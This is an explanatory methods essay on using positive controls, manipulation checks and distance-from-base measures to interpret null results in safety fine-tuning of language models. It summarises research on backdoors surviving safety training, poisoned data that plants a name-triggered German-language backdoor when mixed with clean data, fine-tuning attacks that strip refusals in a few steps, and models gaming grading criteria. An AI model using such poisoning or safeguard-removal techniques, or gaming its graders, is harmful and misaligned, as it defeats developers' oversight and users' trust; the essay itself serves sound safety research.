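# Positive controls for null results in safety fine-tuning experiments

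## Why an unchanged safety score is ambiguous

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety researchers use it as an experimental intervention. They fine-tune a model, then measure whether it still refuses harmful requests, still answers honestly, or still carries a hidden behaviour that someone planted earlier. Often the experiment ends in a null result, meaning that the researchers detect no change in the outcome they measured. A null result is ambiguous because a broken experiment can produce one as easily as a sound experiment can. Laboratory scientists deal with this by adding a positive control, a run or measurement that must show an effect if the experiment works. If the control shows no effect, a null result from that experiment is void.

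In a hypothetical study, a team fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 questions and answers about insurance claims. Before training, the team sends the model 200 harmful requests and counts four harmful answers, a harmful-compliance rate of 2%. After training, it sends the same requests and again counts four. The team concludes in its draft paper that fine-tuning on insurance data leaves the model's safety intact. That may be right, but the rate could also have stayed the same because the training barely altered the model or because the scoring script could not recognise a harmful answer. The draft gives readers no way to tell which explanation is correct.

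### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, usually billions of numbers, fix those probabilities. During fine-tuning a program feeds in an example and looks up how much probability the model gave to each token that really comes next in the example answer. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

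$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ is the weights, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and xₜ is the token at position t. A loss of 1.2 means that the model gave the right tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.30, and a loss of 0.3 means about 0.74.

The program then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

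$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Each such update is called a step, and the learning rate η scales its size. Most training programs rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still controls how far the weights move. If the insurance team processes its examples in batches of 50, one pass through the data takes 100 steps.

A team can fine-tune all of a model's weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full-weight training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains a 4,096 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,096 matrix A, then replaces W with W + BA (usually with a scaling constant on BA). That is 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA is popular because it saves memory, but it also restricts the change in W to matrices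 of rank 8 or lower in this example, so a LoRA run and a full-weight run on the same data may not produce the same behaviours.

Training strength, meaning how hard a run pushes the model, depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of steps, the data and the share of weights trained. A mistake in any of these is easy to overlook. For example, a run with a learning rate a hundred times too low still finishes on schedule, saves a model file and raises no error.

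### How researchers score refusal, honesty and backdoors

Researchers score refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and sorting its replies into refusals and compliance. They may check the replies against a list of stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", give a second language model grading instructions, or have a person sort them.

Honesty is harder to measure, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Careful experiments first record the model's answers to prompts that give it no reason to mislead. They then add a reason, such as a role or an instruction that rewards a false statement, and count the answers that contradict the earlier ones. Cruder experiments count true answers on a question set, so their scores reflect knowledge as well as honesty.

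A backdoor is a behaviour that a model is trained to show only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word or date. Researchers run the same prompts with and without the trigger and compare how often the behaviour appears.

Each of these scores is a share of a limited number of replies, and a model can change a good deal without changing its score. Four compliant replies out of 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under 1% to about 5%, so the insurance team could easily miss a doubling of the rate. A rate of 2% is also so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen if the training had made the model more cautious.

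### Four explanations for the same 2%

The safety score may be unchanged because the training had no real effect on the model that was tested. The learning rate could have been too low, or the insurance team could have trained its LoRA matrices correctly but forgotten to load them, and so scored the original model twice. Identical counts before and after training are a reason to suspect the second error. A manipulation check, a term from psychology, can expose either problem by measuring whether the intervention changed what it was directly meant to change, which in a fine-tuning study is the model's performance on the training task. The insurance team would compare the model's answers to unseen insurance questions before and after training. If those answers did not change, the team has no result about fine-tuning.

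Alternatively, the training changed the model but was too weak or too narrow to reach the behaviour. The model may learn the vocabulary and layout of claims letters early in the run without changing how it handles harmful requests. If the training was too weak, more steps or a higher learning rate on the same data would have shifted refusal. If it was too narrow, no amount of insurance text would have done so, though other data might. The team can measure the distance from base, meaning how much the fine-tuned model differs from its starting point in weights, activations or output probabilities. It can then raise the training strength until something changes, much as toxicologists want a top dose high enough to produce some sign of harm. If compliance stays at 2% all the way up to capability collapse, a large loss of general ability caused by training that is too strong, then weakness is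 a poor explanation but narrowness is still possible.

The model may also have changed in a way the test failed to detect. Suppose the scoring script counts any reply that contains "consult a professional" as a refusal, and the insurance examples have taught the model to end every reply with that advice. The model could then comply with half the harmful requests and still score 2% or less. The team can check for this with a known-positive run, which is a training run expected on prior evidence to change the safety outcome, evaluated through the same pipeline. For example, they might train a second copy of the model on several hundred harmful requests with compliant answers, then score it with the same requests and script. If that copy also scores 2%, the original 2% is not evidence that the first model stayed safe.

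The remaining explanation is the one in the draft, that the behaviour is robust. No check detects robustness directly. It becomes more likely as the other explanations become less likely, but only for the kind and strength of training that the team tried. The faults can also occur together. If a team has both a weak training run and a scoring script that can't detect changes in the behaviour, and fixes only one of them, it will get the same 2% as before and may well take that as confirmation that the behaviour is robust.

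### Where the reasoning comes from

Bench scientists often address this ambiguity by including controls in the same run as the study's own samples. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for designing laboratory research, defines a negative control as a sample known to lack what the test is meant to detect, and a positive control as one that should test positive. Some protocols also set a numerical range for the positive control. For the comet assay, which measures DNA damage in cells, *The miniaturized enzyme-modified comet assay for genotoxicity testing of nanomaterials* treats an experiment as valid only if the effect in the positive control is no more than two standard deviations above or below the historical mean for that cell line.

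PCI Registered Reports, a platform that organises peer review of study plans, uses the Galileo spacecraft as its signature example of a positive control. When Galileo flew past Earth in December 1990, scientists used its instruments to search for life there. They found abundant oxygen, a widespread pigment that absorbs red light, methane far out of chemical equilibrium, and pulsed radio signals. If the instruments had missed life on Earth, failing to detect it on another planet would not have been evidence that the planet was lifeless.

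Psychologists often want to vary something they cannot set directly, such as anxiety, so they create a situation that ought to produce it. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, quote Leon Festinger's 1953 warning, from one of the first articles on laboratory experiments in the field, that experimenters can rarely assume such manipulations will work. They also describe a case in which checking whether the manipulation had worked changed the interpretation of a null result. Stanley Schachter told participants that they would receive electric shocks, to test whether anxious people prefer to wait in company. In some follow-up experiments, the threat did not raise anxiety significantly overall, and a comparison of the randomly assigned groups showed no significant effect. When Schachter regrouped the participants by how anxious they had said they were,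 the relationship appeared. Regrouping gives up random assignment, so this is only correlational evidence for his hypothesis, but it is quite good evidence that the original null result could not count against it.

Drug trials have the most exact vocabulary for this problem. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the trial lacked assay sensitivity. Trials often lack it even when they are well controlled, and they do not reliably distinguish effective drugs from placebo for conditions including depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies. The guideline recommends a three-arm trial that compares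 the new drug, a placebo and a drug already known to work. If only the known drug beats the placebo, the null result is due to the new drug rather than the trial. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial is uninformative about both.

The guideline's passage on side effects is the closest parallel to the insurance study. Researchers may want to claim that a drug does not cause some adverse event because patients on the drug and patients on the placebo had it equally often. According to FDA, such a trial should ordinarily include another group on a treatment that does cause the event, because otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected it. In the insurance study, the insurance data corresponds to the drug, harmful compliance to the adverse event, and a known-positive run to the extra group. The guideline allows an exception where earlier trials of the same design have a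 record of detecting such effects. A fine-tuning team could use the same reasoning if previous studies had repeatedly changed scores on the same benchmark in similar models. But the exception covers only trials that match the earlier ones in their critical features, including dose, endpoint and timing, so it would be hard to apply to a new model with a new scoring script.

The guideline also lists ways a trial's conduct can hide a real difference, and several have counterparts in fine-tuning. Patients who do not take their pills resemble a model whose training never took hold. Enrolling people who respond poorly to the drug is something like choosing a base model that hardly reacts to the data. If patients tend to recover without treatment, the drug has no room to help them, a ceiling effect that mirrors the floor problem at 2%.

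Some journals have since made these checks part of peer review. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Because these journals have agreed to publish null results, they need some protection against uninformative ones. Reviewers for PCI Registered Reports therefore consider whether a plan has enough outcome-neutral tests. These are quality checks, such as positive controls or the absence of floor and ceiling effects, that researchers fix in advance and that do not depend on the main hypothesis. BMC Biology's *registered reports* rules require a full description of any such criteria. PCI Registered Reports can, in severe circumstances, reject a finished paper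 if a crucial test fails, although it accepts that some designs do not permit such tests.

PCI Registered Reports treats "positive control" and "manipulation check" as different fields' names for the same thing. For fine-tuning, it is better to distinguish two checks, because a study can pass either one while failing the other. A manipulation check shows whether the training worked, and a known-positive run shows whether the safety test can detect a change.

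### The case against compulsory manipulation checks

Many psychologists consider manipulation checks obligatory. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, surveyed 101 researchers at a conference, and about 78% called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Hauser and colleagues, however, found one in only 33% of 614 empirical articles from five journals.

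Fayant and colleagues think the majority is mistaken, and so does Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*. In Trafimow's example, an experimenter gives pilots a mental prompt meant to make them more alert, and they then outperform other pilots on a flight simulator. A journal rejects the paper because the experimenter did not measure alertness. That manipulation check would have added expense and very little information, because the better flying already proves that the prompt did something. And if the prompt raised motivation as well as alertness, measuring alertness would not reveal which of the two improved the flying. To settle that, the experimenter has to test the rival explanation directly.

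A manipulation check can also spoil the experiment. Hauser and colleagues point out that asking participants a question can itself affect them. In one study, sadness lowered people's life satisfaction, but not if the experimenters had first asked about their feelings. In another set of experiments, an effect appeared only when participants had answered the check beforehand. Hauser and colleagues would often prefer to test the manipulation in a separate pilot study. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, reply that a prediction of the form "a change in x will produce a change in y" presupposes that x changed. They think researchers can always find some way to check this, and should replace a clumsy check with a cleverer one.

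Even if the critics are right about experiments that find an effect, their main argument doesn't apply to a null result, because it depends on the effect. Better flying is evidence that the prompt worked, but an unchanged 2% gives no such evidence about the insurance training. Trafimow accepts this, calling the check pointless after a success but "perhaps sensible" after a failure, when the experimenter needs to know whether to blame the manipulation or the hypothesis. Sigall and Mills, whose 1998 paper began much of this dispute, made a similar concession.

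Psychologists have to work hard to avoid disturbing participants when they take a measurement, but this worry also mostly disappears with an ordinary fine-tuned model, because its weights are fixed during testing. The team can ask it insurance questions in one conversation and make harmful requests in another, and neither affects the other unless the system has a memory that links conversations.

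Fayant and colleagues distrust manipulation checks even after a null result, for two reasons that still apply to language models. The change that the check detects may come from something that merely accompanies the intended change, and a passed check does not show that the manipulation was strong. For example, a higher insurance score may mean only that the model has learned to answer in the expected format, and it does not show whether the training came close to altering refusal. A failed manipulation check can therefore be enough to discard a null result, but a passed one shows only that the training had some effect. The strength of the training and the sensitivity of the safety test need separate evidence.

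### False nulls mislead in both directions

In the insurance study, the unchanged score is good news because the developer wants the model to keep refusing. The same experimental faults can also make an unwanted behaviour seem to persist. Training that is too weak makes a safeguard look durable when researchers attack it, and a backdoor look impossible to remove when they try to remove it. Claims that a model's refusals resist tampering are therefore open to doubt, as are the sleeper-agent experiments of 2024, in which backdoors outlasted safety training. A false null might lead a developer to publish weights whose safeguards outsiders can easily remove, or lead researchers to abandon a remedy that would have worked at a higher learning rate.

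The drug-trial guideline's point about incentives applies to both cases. Researchers who hope to show a difference have a strong reason to run a trial well, because most errors shrink the difference. Researchers who hope to show no difference have much less reason to do so. A partial safeguard is to set an equivalence margin, the largest change that the researchers decide in advance to treat as no meaningful change. Sloppy measurement adds noise, which widens the confidence interval and makes it harder to rule out a change larger than the margin. The insurance team set no margin and simply compared 2% with 2%, so using fewer prompts or cutting the training short would only have made its conclusion easier to reach.

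## Checking that the model learned the training task

The insurance team's manipulation check is only as reliable as its measure of learning. A falling loss curve is not enough, because the loss can fall a long way while the model learns nothing relevant to the experiment.

### Choosing the task and measuring the gain

The team should score the base model before choosing a training task. If the base model already answers 95% of insurance questions correctly, even perfect training could add only five points, so it would be hard to tell a successful run from one that did nothing. A low starting score can also mislead. The model may know the answer but write a paragraph where the scoring script expects a single letter. Its score will then rise sharply after a few training steps because it has learned the format. Putting two or three solved examples in the base model's prompt removes most of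 that artificial gain.

Next, the team holds some examples out of training. A random split can leak if the dataset contains paraphrases of the same question, because the model may then recall an answer it saw in training. Splitting by source document or by type of policy is safer.

The team then puts the same held-out questions to both models, with the same prompts and sampling settings. Suppose there are 400 questions. The base model gets 164 right (41%) and the tuned model gets 292 right (73%). Because the questions are the same, the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If b questions went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, out of n, the gain and its standard error are

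$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 140 and c = 12, the gain is 32 points (95% confidence interval about 27 to 37), so this model learned something from the training.

That interval accounts for chance in which questions the team chose, but not for differences between training runs, which can be larger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of models with almost the same recipe and measured how often the models had picked up a habit of answering in German. The average was 58.7% in one set and 36.7% in the other. A team with the resources should train with several random seeds and report every run.

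### What each measure can miss

Training loss costs nothing, since the training program prints it anyway. It falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the training answers, for whatever reason. After many passes through the data the reason may be memorisation. It may also be something duller. Suppose every answer in the insurance data has 60 tokens, of which 45 belong to a standard greeting and disclaimer and only 15 state whether the policy covers the claim. The model learns the template and nothing else:

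| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 45 template tokens | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Average loss on the 15 decision tokens | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Average loss on the whole answer | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| Correct decisions on 400 held-out claims | 164 (41%) | 168 (42%) |

If 30 decisions changed from wrong to right and 26 changed from right to wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5. A plot of the loss would still look like a success, because the loss has more than halved.

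Held-out loss, measured on examples the model never trained on, helps detect memorisation. It would not have helped here, because the unseen answers contain the same greeting and disclaimer, so their loss also falls to 0.49. The team would have to compute the loss on the decision tokens alone. Held-out loss can also hide real learning, because it may rise when a model becomes overconfident, even as the model answers more questions correctly.

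Task accuracy is closer to what most people mean by learning, but it's a coarse measure. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the probability of the right answer can rise from 5% to 40% without changing any of the model's replies.

When a training task has no right answers, such as teaching a habit or a tone, the natural measure is the share of replies to held-out prompts that show the trained behaviour. This measure can miss differences that remain in the model's probabilities. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models that had the same kind of fine-tuning but whose pretraining data was mixed differently. The fine-tuning loss curves were similar, and misaligned text almost vanished from the models' free writing in both conditions. But when the researchers used prompts designed to elicit the misaligned continuation and measured its probability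 directly, one group still gave it a higher probability than the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A rise in average reward shows that the model has learned to get higher scores, but on a coding task this may mean writing code that passes the supplied tests and fails on every other input. Testing the model on held-out tasks with an independent scorer addresses this problem. A flat reward is also hard to interpret, because many methods learn by comparing several answers to the same prompt, and there is nothing to learn from if all of them earn full marks. A quick test for this is the share of prompts on which the answers earned different rewards.

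For most supervised studies, held-out accuracy or behaviour rate should carry the argument, with the loss curves as supporting evidence.

### The trainability condition

Developers who claim that a model resists harmful fine-tuning are relying on a null result, and they need a version of this check that compares two models. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out conditions that a defence of this kind should meet. One of them, trainability, requires that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks about as fast as the undefended one:

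$$G_{\text{defended}}(t_1) \approx G_{\text{undefended}}(t_2), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

G(t) is the best score a model reaches on a harmless dataset with t steps of training, and ε is the largest difference in steps the researchers will tolerate. Rosati and colleagues define the best score as a minimum, so the measure has to be something like a loss, where lower is better, rather than accuracy.

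Rosati and colleagues call the condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. That's fair for judging a defence, but the condition is very important for interpreting a null result. If harmless training fails too, the experiment has shown only that the model is hard to train, not that its safeguards are durable.

Two models that both learn nothing would satisfy the formula as written. This makes it important to follow Rosati and colleagues' accompanying advice to pick tasks that language models do badly without further training, so that a large improvement is visible afterwards. They chose VIGGO, a dataset in which the model must turn a sentence about a video game into a structured list of facts, and used 300 examples for training and 200 for testing. Llama-2-7b-chat started at 0.1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference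 answer that runs from 0 to 1.

Rosati and colleagues showed why the check is worth running. They trained a simple defence into the model and then attacked it by fine-tuning on harmful questions with harmful answers. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated the model's replies 1.22 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, the same as before the attack. But the defended model could not learn VIGGO either, and at step 75 it answered a question about how to clog someone's toilet with a string of disconnected words. Gibberish gets a low harmfulness rating, so the rating alone doesn't show that the defence worked. The researchers meant the exercise only to illustrate the measurements and don't claim that the defence works.

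### Test-task training in *Deep Ignorance*

Researchers can also train a model on a task to check the test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, mainly to see whether the resulting ignorance would withstand later attacks. The filtered models scored worse than an unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They may have lacked the knowledge, or the filter may also have removed many exam-style documents, leaving the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions.

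To separate these explanations, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 35.55 million tokens, from the training split of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They ran their keyword filter over this data first, so that it would teach the format without the biology. If unfamiliarity had been holding the filtered model back, its WMDP-Bio score should have moved towards the unfiltered model's. These are the scores, in percent:

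| Benchmark | Unfiltered, before | Unfiltered, after | Filtered, before | Filtered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (questions without easy shortcuts) | 43.55 | 45.62 | 33.87 | 35.83 |
| MMLU | 45.70 | 43.57 | 44.74 | 41.58 |
| LAMBADA | 51.87 | 61.58 | 54.10 | 61.73 |
| PIQA | 76.55 | 75.69 | 76.66 | 76.22 |
| HellaSwag | 55.22 | 55.68 | 55.84 | 55.70 |

Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed close to ten. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model really lacks the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. They say the gains were small because both models had already been trained on 8.43 billion tokens of instruction data, much of it in multiple-choice form.

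Their explanation is plausible, but the format training is itself an intervention with a null result, and it lacks a clear manipulation check. MMLU is the benchmark closest to the training data, and both models got worse at it. The large improvement on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, proves that the run changed the models, but not that it made them better at handling the multiple-choice format. Either the models had no more to learn about the format, as O'Brien and colleagues believe, or the training didn't work well. Measuring format skill directly would help settle this, for example by comparing the total probability each model assigns to the four answer letters before and after training.

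### When the model already does what the labels show

The task-learning check does not work at all for behaviour-compatible training, a common kind of experiment in which the model already behaves as the labels ask on the training prompts and shows its unwanted behaviour only on other prompts. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it write insults when a trigger appears in the prompt, and is otherwise polite and helpful. Researchers try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary questions with polite, helpful answers, because in practice a developer would not know the trigger. The model answers nearly all these questions politely both before and after training, so there is no gain to report.

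There may not be much learning either. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score z for candidate token k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the candidate, and y is 1 for the token in the label and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.30, the gradient on that token's score is −0.70. At a probability of 0.99 it is −0.01, seventy times smaller. In the extreme case the labels are answers sampled from the model itself. Each token then turns up as the label exactly as often as the model predicts, so y averages out to p and the expected gradient at the start is zero. The loss is already at its floor (which is above zero, because the model is unsure of its own next word).

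Researchers more often take the answers from a different model. The model being trained then has something to learn, but much of it is the other model's phrasing. The loss goes down a little, and it's easy to mistake this for evidence that the model learned what the safety training was meant to teach.

Some defences deliberately exploit small gradients. Rosati and colleagues describe one, by Zhou and colleagues, that attaches removable weights trained on harmful examples. While these weights are attached, the loss on harmful examples is very low, so further training on such examples should barely update the rest of the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a related effect in *Inoculation Prompting*. When they fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour with a prompt that explicitly asked for it, the models learned less of the behaviour. Prompts that elicited the behaviour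 more strongly before training gave more protection. Small gradients would explain that, although the models may also have learned to associate the behaviour with the request.

A small gradient does not guarantee a small change in the weights, however. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of ordinary length. Steps in inconsistent directions partly cancel, but the weights can still drift. When a backdoor survives behaviour-compatible training, the weights may therefore have changed substantially or hardly at all, and the score on the training task cannot be used to tell which.

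### Adding a visible marker to the labels

Researchers can check that the model learned from the training by adding a harmless habit to the labels that the model doesn't yet have. For example, they might rewrite every polite answer so that it ends with a remark about the weather. The rate of weather remarks on held-out questions starts near zero, and if it reaches 95%, the model clearly learned from the labels. If it stays near zero, the backdoor's survival is unsurprising because the model didn't learn the training task.

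The objection is that adding a marker makes the treatment different and probably stronger, because labels with a marker produce large, consistent gradients that plain labels do not. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the sleeper-agent experiments on Llama models, gives this objection some support. Training on answers in pirate speech removed several backdoors that plain helpful answers had left in place. The paper suggests that the pirate habit may have spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the backdoor there, in which case the marker caused the removal.

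I can't think of a way to avoid this with a single run, so it is better to train two models with the same learning rate, number of steps and prompts, one on plain labels and one on marked labels.

If the model in the marked run learns the marker and the backdoor survives in both models, a learning rate that was too low is no longer a good explanation. If the backdoor survives only in the model trained on plain labels, then those labels provided too weak a training signal to change the model, and it would be wrong to conclude that the backdoor resists fine-tuning in general.

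### Data that has no effect on its own

Even a well-run experiment that shows the model learned the training task may not support the claim that a dataset is harmless. Clarke and colleagues found training examples that had no effect on their own but installed a backdoor when combined with benign data.

One experiment used Qwen3-8B, prompted to answer only in German, to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Only replies that were plain lists of integers were kept, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these "poisoned" examples never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The same 5,000 examples were then mixed with 100,000 clean ones, in which the original model had continued number lists for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72.0%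 of the time and everyone else in English.

More training does not explain the difference. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the largest mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it never exceeded 4.0%. A team that suspected a weak run and only trained for longer would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

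Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can attribute the German influence to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists. Clean examples show the same task without the influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their formula, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with Michael is

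$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model on the task and on the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. That 0.76 is close to 72% is not evidence for the model, because the constants are illustrative.

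The clean examples are also a reason to be cautious about the low-gradient argument. The original model generated them, so their expected gradient was close to zero at the start of training. They began to affect training once the poisoned examples had moved the model away from its old answers.

The effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the names or replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, showed the effect without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, which the regression does not explain. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA on these two small models. The increase was modest in a more worrying test, which used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. Misaligned replies under the training prompt rose from 6.7% with poisoned data alone to 15.7% with the mixture, compared with 4.3%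 for the untrained model.

The order of the training data can matter as well as the mixture. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning left two behaviours at or near zero. A second round trained one of them, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal, and both increased. Without the first round, the second increased only the behaviour it targeted. Anyone who tested the model between the rounds would have reported that the first dataset had no effect.

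A run on that data alone therefore doesn't justify a conclusion as broad as "the data had no effect." The insurance team can conclude only that 5,000 insurance examples, by themselves, left refusal unchanged in one model at one set of training settings. If the developer plans to mix them with 100,000 ordinary customer-service chats, the team needs to train a model on the mix and test it.

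## Measuring how far the model moved from its base

When a backdoor survives training on polite answers that the model would have given anyway, researchers can check whether the training changed anything by comparing the tuned model directly with its base. The score on the training task can't show this. Researchers compare the weights, the activations or the output probabilities, and these measures often disagree.

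### Weights

The relative weight change is the size of the update divided by the size of the original weights:

$$d_W = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The insurance team would subtract each base matrix from its tuned counterpart, take the norm of the difference and divide it by the norm of the base matrix. It should do this for each layer and for the whole model, because a large change in a few layers can have little effect on the total.

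In a LoRA run the update is sBA, where s is the scaling constant. The team can get its norm from the small matrices alone:

$$\lVert sBA \rVert_F = s\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\left[(B^\top B)(A A^\top)\right]}$$

At rank 8, both products inside the trace are 8 by 8 matrices. The norm of A alone doesn't measure how far the model moved, because training programs usually fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. A therefore has a sizeable norm before the first step, when the update is still zero.

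If the change is exactly zero, the team has probably compared the wrong files, but rounding can also produce a zero. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001, typical of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001, is lost to rounding unless the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) met this problem when their reinforcement-learning runs appeared to leave many weights unchanged. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but every weight had changed.

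### Activations

Activations are the vectors that each layer computes for each token. To measure how far they moved, the team fixes a set of prompts, a layer ℓ and a token position, such as the last token before the reply. It runs exactly the same text through both models and averages the relative difference over the N prompts:

$$d_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert}$$

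This average includes movement in any direction. To measure only the movement that all the prompts share, researchers average the difference vectors before taking the norm, so that shifts in opposite directions cancel.

### Output probabilities

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. At a single position in a reply, it is a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

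$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. KL(tuned‖base) is large when the tuned model gives substantial probability to tokens that the base model almost never produced, whereas KL(base‖tuned) is large when the tuned model gives little probability to tokens that the base model favoured. If the chance of refusing falls from 0.9999 to 0.5, KL(tuned‖base) is about 3.9 nats and KL(base‖tuned) is only 0.69. KL(tuned‖base) is therefore better at detecting compliance in a model that used to refuse nearly everything. Below, "KL" means KL(tuned‖base) unless a study used something else.

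To compute the KL divergence, the team samples replies from the tuned model and feeds each prompt and reply to both the tuned model and its base. At every position, it converts each model's raw scores for the whole vocabulary into probabilities, without temperature scaling, and computes the KL between the two distributions. It then averages over replies at each position. Because the replies come from the tuned model, the sum of these averages estimates the KL between the two models' distributions over whole replies. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar procedure but averages the KL in both directions, so its figures are not directly comparable.

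The team should do this separately for held-out insurance questions and for harmful requests. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety training method, reports high KL on safety prompts and very low KL on general ones. An average over both sets would have hidden that difference. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports separate values for prompts about ethics, toxicity and unfamiliar inputs.

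### A worked example

Suppose the base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusing token 90% of the time, and the tuned model does so 60% of the time. If we sort all tokens into those that begin a refusal and those that don't,

$$0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.90} + 0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

The figure of 0.31 nats is exact if the proportions within each group stay the same, and a minimum otherwise. It is also the total for the whole reply if each opening still leads to the same continuations as before. Yet the share of replies that don't open with a refusal has risen from 10% to 40%.

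A second run changes the model's style but not its refusals, and moves it 0.01 nats per token from the base. This is a slight change, about the same as raising the chance of writing "can't" instead of "cannot" from 50% to 57%. Over 300 tokens it adds up to 3 nats, almost ten times the total for the run that damaged refusal. Total distance is therefore not a reliable measure of how much safety behavior changed.

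KL also registers the fall from 90% to 60%, which a safety test that always takes the most probable token could miss.

Real divergences also include many differences in style. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher's safer behaviour and classifies the tokens on which the two models diverge. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. The remaining 51.7% came from function words and other tokens with no clear bearing on safety.

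### Refusal in the first few tokens

KL at the start of a reply is more informative about refusal than total KL. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its replies were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot".

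Fine-tuning can undo these openings quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. KL divergence from the original model was much higher on early tokens than on later ones.

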